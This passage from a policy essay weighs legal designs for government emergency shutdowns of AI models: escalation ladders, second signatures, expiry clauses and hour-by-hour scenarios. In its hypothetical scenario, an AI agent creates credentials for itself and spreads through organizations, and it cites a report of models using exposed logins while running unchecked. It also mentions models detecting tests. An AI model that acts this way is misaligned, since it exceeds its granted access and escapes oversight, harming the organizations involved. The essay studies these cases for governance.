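Users had even less time to become dependent on Fable 5, which had been public for three days when it went offline. Anthropic also kept its other models running. Legion's lawsuit is the main public claim of harm from a customer. According to HSF Kramer, Legion says its Canadian teams' loss of access significantly affected its business.

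Anthropic's own losses from the June shutdown are unclear. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for them, but it describes a prospectus in which Anthropic warns investors of "significant reputational harm" if the government imposes similar restrictions again. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that customers left.

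The best available figures on switching come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a little-known website. The article used data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models from many companies. The table gives some of these companies' shares of the text developers sent to models, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Company | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
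|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The article concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points of share, mostly to the Chinese company Z.ai. But it measures the loss from the week Fable 5 launched, when curiosity had probably raised Anthropic's share. Measured from the week before, the loss was 1.5 points. DeepSeek and Google lost more than that over the same period, though nobody had shut down their models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that month at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and it would probably have taken customers from all its competitors even without the order.

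Total traffic on OpenRouter was also growing. Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the launch to 5.6 trillion in the last week of June, while Fable 5 was offline. Chinese models had been gaining since March, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending on the platform, so the loss of a few high-spending customers would hardly show in the table.

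The shutdown may have changed plans more than traffic. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), the consultant Paul Triolo predicts that companies and governments will look at models from outside the United States until Washington clarifies its criteria. In *The Off Switch*, the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka advises clients to list the work that depends on one model and make sure another could take over. The firm also warns that protecting users' privacy can widen a shutdown, so other developers may now record their users' nationalities in case of a similar order.

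If customers keep a backup, the next shutdown will do less damage, so by the break-even test officials would need less evidence to justify it. But many of the backups will be models with published weights. A government that halts hosted models too readily could move users to models it can't halt.

### Whether an accident would do more harm

Supporters of a shutdown power can reply that a disaster would chill the industry far more than the power would. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and decided to close the rest by 2022, although the accident had not damaged any of them. The accident clearly changed the government's timetable, though decades of German opposition to nuclear power also contributed to the decision.

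The damage from an AI accident could also spread to other developers through insurance. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). After a large loss, insurers might refuse to cover even careful developers.

Other accidents have harmed one company without harming the rest of its industry. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept expanding its robotaxi service after Cruise shut down. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in five months, airlines bought other planes. Fukushima is also a memorable case, and people who cite it seldom mention the many industrial accidents that had little lasting effect. AI might resemble nuclear power more than aviation if the public thinks every large model has the same fault.

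The reply also depends on officials using the power in time. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It could have grounded the plane, but instead it warned pilots and let the plane keep flying. The second crash killed 157 people. The United States then grounded the plane for 20 months, which cost Boeing around $20 billion.

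Suppose a serious AI accident would cost the industry $500 billion in lost business, and companies give up $5 billion worth of work a year because they fear the shutdown power. The power would be worth having for the industry's sake alone if it lowered the yearly chance of such an accident by more than one percentage point. If officials hesitated as the FAA did, the industry could lose the $5 billion every year and still have the accident.

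## Designs that combine fixed rules with bounded discretion

The FAA waited too long after the first 737 MAX crash, and the Commerce Department may have gone too far with Fable 5. A law that relies entirely on officials' judgment allows both mistakes. Fixed triggers have gaps too. The House bill's list of incidents, for example, would not have covered the Fable 5 jailbreak. Several proposals therefore set some parts of the power in advance and leave the rest to officials, within limits.

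### A ladder of measures

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators arrange their sanctions as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the company keeps resisting, the regulator moves up through warnings, fines and criminal charges to revoking the company's license. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the base, because companies could see the harsher sanctions above. Companies know that a regulator whose only sanction is closure has to ignore most offenses.

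A ladder like this would help with the flood-plain problem. Officials may be unwilling to switch off a model that hospitals depend on, but a company could well believe they would bar it from taking new customers. The law would fix the steps, and officials would decide when to move from one to the next. Going through the steps takes time, so officials would need permission to skip some in an emergency, provided they wrote down why.

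O'Brien, Ee and Williams drew up a similar list for AI developers in *Deployment Corrections* (2023). A developer could block certain users, limit how often people used the model, remove a capability, forbid a type of use or withdraw the model altogether. The paper urged developers to prepare these steps in advance and to get customers to agree that developers may take them. It covered only models whose developers still controlled access.

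The 2023 list left the choice to the developer. A law could adapt it into a series of escalating steps for officials and set the evidence they need for each one. Under the break-even test, one credible report might justify blocking an account for a day, while halting a whole model should require much more evidence.

### Fines that officials can't trade away

A second design separates non-compliance from danger and gives officials discretion only over danger. A company that misses a report pays a fixed daily fine that no official can waive or increase. Officials can halt a model only under a narrow emergency power, which a late report doesn't trigger. Officials therefore can't offer to waive a fine in return for favors such as free compute.

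Fixed fines have drawbacks too. A fine that would ruin a small developer might not bother a large one, so the law would have to set it as a share of revenue. Someone also has to write the duties that the fines enforce. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations asked Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory (ARI, 2026). Their letter doesn't discuss emergency orders, which need separate treatment because even a company that meets every standard may release a dangerous model.

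### Requiring a second opinion

Congress could also require two people to agree before a halt order takes effect. The House bill makes the Secretary of Homeland Security consult two other officials but lets the Secretary overrule both.

Banking law has a stricter version for protecting a failed bank's uninsured depositors at unusual cost. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the protection, and the Treasury Secretary must then agree after consulting the president. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, and all of these officials had agreed by Sunday evening. That was quick for a decision involving so many people, but an AI emergency could require a faster one.

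Requiring a second official to approve an order to stop an AI system means that fewer harmless systems are stopped, but more dangerous ones are missed. Suppose, for illustration, that an official would stop 90% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones. Among 100 systems, 5 of them dangerous, this official would stop an average of 4.5 dangerous systems and 19 harmless ones. If a second official with the same error rates judged independently and both had to agree, they would stop an average of 4.05 dangerous systems and 3.8 harmless ones.

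If the loss is $1 billion and a stop costs $20 million, as assumed earlier, the second signature saves $304 million on needless stops but costs $441 million through missed dangers. If a stop costs $200 million, the second signature saves $3,040 million and costs $360 million. A second signature therefore makes sense for an expensive stop, such as halting a whole model, but probably not for a cheaper one, such as suspending one account.

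The example assumes that the officials judge independently. Two cabinet secretaries who serve the same president may have the same instructions, so a technical expert would be a better second signer. Requiring a second signature also makes it easier to do a company a favor, because either official can block an order by refusing to sign. To discourage this, the law could require anyone who refuses to give written reasons.

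### The Atlantic Council's plan

In July 2026, after Fable 5 came back, the Atlantic Council proposed a plan that combines several of these ideas. Commerce would first publish its criteria for restricting a model that is already in use. At a minimum, they would cover:

- the capabilities that trigger a review;
- the severity that separates a flaw the company can patch from a national-security emergency;
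- the notice a company gets before an order takes effect;
- the process for appealing an order or narrowing it.

Some technical details could stay classified. Congress would then write the criteria into law, along with a definition of what the government may and may not demand from developers. Such a definition might have settled whether officials could accept a compute allocation from Anthropic while its models were offline.

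Congress would also divide the work among agencies. Commerce's export bureau would need a written finding from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before restricting a model, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would supply threat information. The Atlantic Council prefers the center to the National Security Agency as the lead tester because the center works under public agreements. But in July the center was short of money and had no confirmed director.

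Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, emergency orders against widely used products would expire after 30 days, and the government would have to send a written finding of harm to the commerce and intelligence committees of Congress within 48 hours. The Atlantic Council borrowed the requirements for a finding and notice from the laws on sanctions and foreign investment.

Under these rules, the government would have had to give Congress its evidence by Sunday evening, two days after the June order. The rules might also have prevented the order. By Anthropic's account, the center's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, so they might have refused to issue the required finding. If David Sacks was right about the jailbreak, that refusal would have left a dangerous product online. The plan would be safer if officials could issue a very short-lived order without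 a finding and needed a finding only to extend it.

Klaassen and Frazier found gaps in kill-switch proposals, including who may use the power, when they may use it, and what they should shut off. The Atlantic Council's plan settles who may use it and partly settles when. It gives little guidance on what to shut off, because companies have a way to get an order narrowed but officials don't have to start with a narrow one.

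Feldgoise and colleagues suggest questions that would fill this gap. Officials should establish where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A law could require every order to answer these questions in writing. If an official can't answer them, the order may well go to the wrong company.

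Klaassen and Frazier also ask in their title whether anyone should hold the power at all. Leaving the decision to companies would avoid political abuse, but a company loses money when it stops its own product. It would also be hard to persuade voters to accept company control. In a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, half of US adults said AI development should pause.

### A missing report, hour by hour

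Two invented cases show how three designs would work. In the first, a developer must file the results of its cyberattack tests by noon on a Monday, but nothing arrives. Officials can't tell whether the employee responsible is ill and the model is harmless, or the tests went badly and managers are stalling.

The rule-only law imposes a fine of $1 million a day and requires a halt after 72 hours. The discretion-only law lets an official take "appropriate" action. The combined law imposes the same fine, then requires an inspection, and allows a halt only if the model fails its tests or the company keeps the testers out.

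| Time | Rules only | Discretion only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | The fine starts | An official decides whether to do anything | The fine starts |
| Tuesday noon | The fine continues | The official may accept an excuse or halt the model | Government testers get access to the model |
| Thursday noon | The official must halt the model | The company may still be negotiating | The testers show the company their results and give it a day to reply |
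| Friday noon | The model stays off until the report arrives | No deadline applies | The testers issue a written finding, and the model stays on if it passed |
| What the company can contest | Whether the report was late | Whether the official acted unreasonably | Whether the report was late, what the tests showed, and how far any order goes |

Under the rule-only law, every customer loses a harmless model on Thursday over a missing document, even if the employee was ill. If managers were stalling, they can avoid the halt by filing a report with little substance on Wednesday. The company can't argue that the halt does more harm than good, because that isn't a factor under the law.

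Under the discretion-only law, a sensible official would phone the company, hear about the illness and wait a day. But another official could halt the model at one o'clock on Monday, and a third could accept a friend's excuse for months. Nobody would go to court over the third official's favor. The company could challenge the halt, but it would have to show that the official's choice was unreasonable, which is hard when the law's only standard is "appropriate".

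Under the combined law, the careless company pays $4 million in fines and undergoes a few days of inspection if it files on Friday. The law's main weakness is that a dangerous model stays on until the testers finish, so officials should be able to use the emergency power as soon as the testers find signs of danger, without waiting for Friday. The testers may also miss something in three days, especially if the model detects that it is being tested.

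### A spreading agent, hour by hour

In the second case, a hospital finds an AI agent in its records system at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and traces it to a customer of a large developer. The agent is already inside eight organizations, and that number is doubling every six hours. As in the scenario by Colgan and colleagues, the agent has created extra credentials for itself under the customer's billing arrangement, so nobody has a full list of what it can access.

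The rule-only law requires a halt of the whole model once 20 organizations have confirmed a break-in, and allows nothing before that. The discretion-only law again allows "appropriate" action. Under the combined law, an official on night duty can suspend accounts for up to 24 hours. Anything broader needs the signatures of both the Secretary and the head of the testing center, and expires after 72 hours unless an independent reviewer confirms it.

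| Time | Organizations if nobody acts | Rules only | Discretion only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | Officials wait for confirmations | The official may still be asleep | The duty officer suspends the known account and orders the developer to keep its logs |
| 1 hour | 9 | Officials wait | A quick official halts the whole model | The developer looks for related accounts |
| 3 hours | 11 | Officials wait | A cautious official asks for more evidence | The duty officer suspends the related accounts |
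| 6 hours | 16 | Officials wait | The cautious official is still waiting | The agent reappears, and both signers halt all agents that use the model |
| 18 hours | 64 | The 20th confirmation arrives, and officials halt the whole model | No deadline applies | The developer sees the evidence and asks for a narrower order |
| 55 hours (Monday, 9 a.m.) | About 4,600 | The model is still off | The cautious official finally acts | Congress has received notice, and the reviewer is examining the order |

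The fixed number fails here because organizations take time to notice a break-in and confirm it. By the time 20 have confirmed one, the agent has broken into 64. The law then requires officials to switch off the whole model, even if stopping its agents would be enough, and allows the developer to contest only the count.

The quick official with full discretion gets the best result, stopping the agent after it has reached nine organizations. Under the combined law the agent reaches 16, because officials try the narrow measures first and those fail. Trying them first adds seven victims but avoids cutting off every customer on the first night. If the first suspension had worked, hardly anyone else would have noticed. The cautious official has the same powers as the quick one but lets the agent reach about 4,600 organizations, and a legislature can't know which of the two will be on duty.

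Under the combined law, the developer can dispute whether an account is linked to the agent, how broad the second order is, and any extension. A customer whose harmless agents went offline could send evidence to the reviewer. If officials had full discretion, neither would have anything definite to dispute until the case reached a court.

All three designs assume that the agent hasn't moved to machines outside the developer's control. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

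### Whether safeguards cost too much time

Critics of safeguards can point out that the number of organizations the agent reaches in this example doubles every six hours. Each half hour of delay increases the number by about 6%, and a 48-hour hearing before the first order would multiply it by 256. Only safeguards that take minutes, such as a phone call to a second official or a one-paragraph statement of reasons, should come before such an order. A written finding, notice to Congress and a hearing can follow the order without delaying it.

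In the known incidents, noticing the problem took longer than getting any official's approval would have. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. Taking an hour to reach a second official would have added about 1% to that time.

A faster agent would be too quick for any official. If the number of victims doubled every six minutes, it would grow 32-fold in the half hour before the duty officer acted. Refineries and chemical plants handle such speeds with automatic systems, which, Feldgoise and colleagues write, halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. OpenAI told Congress on September 2 that it was building toward fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe misalignment, according to Alex Goryachev, who writes about AI governance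 on his own website.

Automatic shutdown leaves almost no room for discretion and is prone to the same errors as other fixed rules. A refinery can measure pressure directly, but nobody can measure misalignment as reliably, so an automatic system would sometimes stop harmless work. A law could limit this damage by keeping automatic pauses short and narrow and letting people decide whether to extend them.

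### When officials use a different law

The hardest objection is that an official can avoid all of these limits by using another statute. In June, Commerce used export controls although the White House had just set up a voluntary review, and the Pentagon had already relied on two procurement laws. Presidents also have "over 130 standby statutory powers" once they declare an emergency, says Scott Lincicome, an economist at the Cato Institute, according to AlterNet's *'Breathtaking': Conservative details 'legal landmines' Republicans ignored to boost Trump*.

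A careful AI law could make this problem worse, because each safeguard gives officials another reason to use an older law that lacks it. A quick procedure, such as the duty officer's power to suspend an account, would help with officials who only want to stop a danger, but not with those who want to punish a company.

Congress could make the new procedure the only lawful way to take an AI model offline in an emergency. It has the authority to do this in most cases because presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress, not the Constitution (Goitein, 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*), and Congress can withdraw powers it has granted.

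The best precedent is from 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Congress had provided other procedures for such strikes, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman about eight weeks after the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. He also warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) applies that line to President Trump.

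The wording of an "only route" clause matters because an official who cites another statute will say that Congress did consent. In 1978 Congress made its new surveillance law, together with the criminal wiretap laws, the "exclusive means" of wiretapping inside the United States. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration wiretapped without the required court orders. It argued that Congress had permitted this by authorizing military force, and that the Constitution allowed it anyway. In 2008 Congress tightened the clause so that only a law expressly authorizing surveillance could count as an exception. The wiretapping stayed secret for four years, but the public would notice if a popular AI model went offline, so the company could at least sue immediately.

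An AI clause would have to cover orders like the June letter, which formally restricted only foreigners. But if it covered every order that affects a model, Commerce might be unable to stop someone from sending weights to a hostile army, and a court might be unable to stop a fraud. It would probably be better to apply the safeguards only to executive orders or letters that in practice force a widely used model offline. Each would need a written finding and would expire on schedule, whichever law officials cited. Officials could still use export controls, but not to avoid the safeguards.

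Congress tried to restrain emergency powers in the 1970s by adding "friction" to them after a series of executive abuses, according to the Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*. One of the laws let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled this kind of legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs enough votes to override a presidential veto if the president objects. There are 54 national emergencies still in force, up from 30 in 2013, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment.

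This history suggests that the Atlantic Council's notice to Congress would inform legislators without giving them much power to end an order. An expiry clause is stronger if the order lapses unless someone outside the executive confirms it. A court is better suited to confirming orders than Congress, where a vote on one company's model might depend on how many allies the company had there.

The Bulwark's *Reining in Rogue Presidents* recommends replacing the broad standards in the older laws with precise ones. This more ambitious change would address the source of the problem, but Congress would have to rewrite many statutes, probably over a veto, and some of them need broad wording for emergencies unrelated to AI.

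Even a perfectly drafted "only route" clause works only if someone enforces it. Pollack (2026) argues in *Governance by Shakedown* that the administration uses legal pretexts as leverage, and that this works even when courts rule against it. Officials can also threaten a company's contracts without issuing any order. The Atlantic Council concedes that a statute can't stop a future administration from acting differently, but says it would give courts a clear standard to enforce. Anthropic settled in nineteen days without suing over the export order, and the steel companies waited eight weeks for the Supreme Court to rule. To help a company that is losing money every day, the clause would also need to require a judge to rule within a few days.
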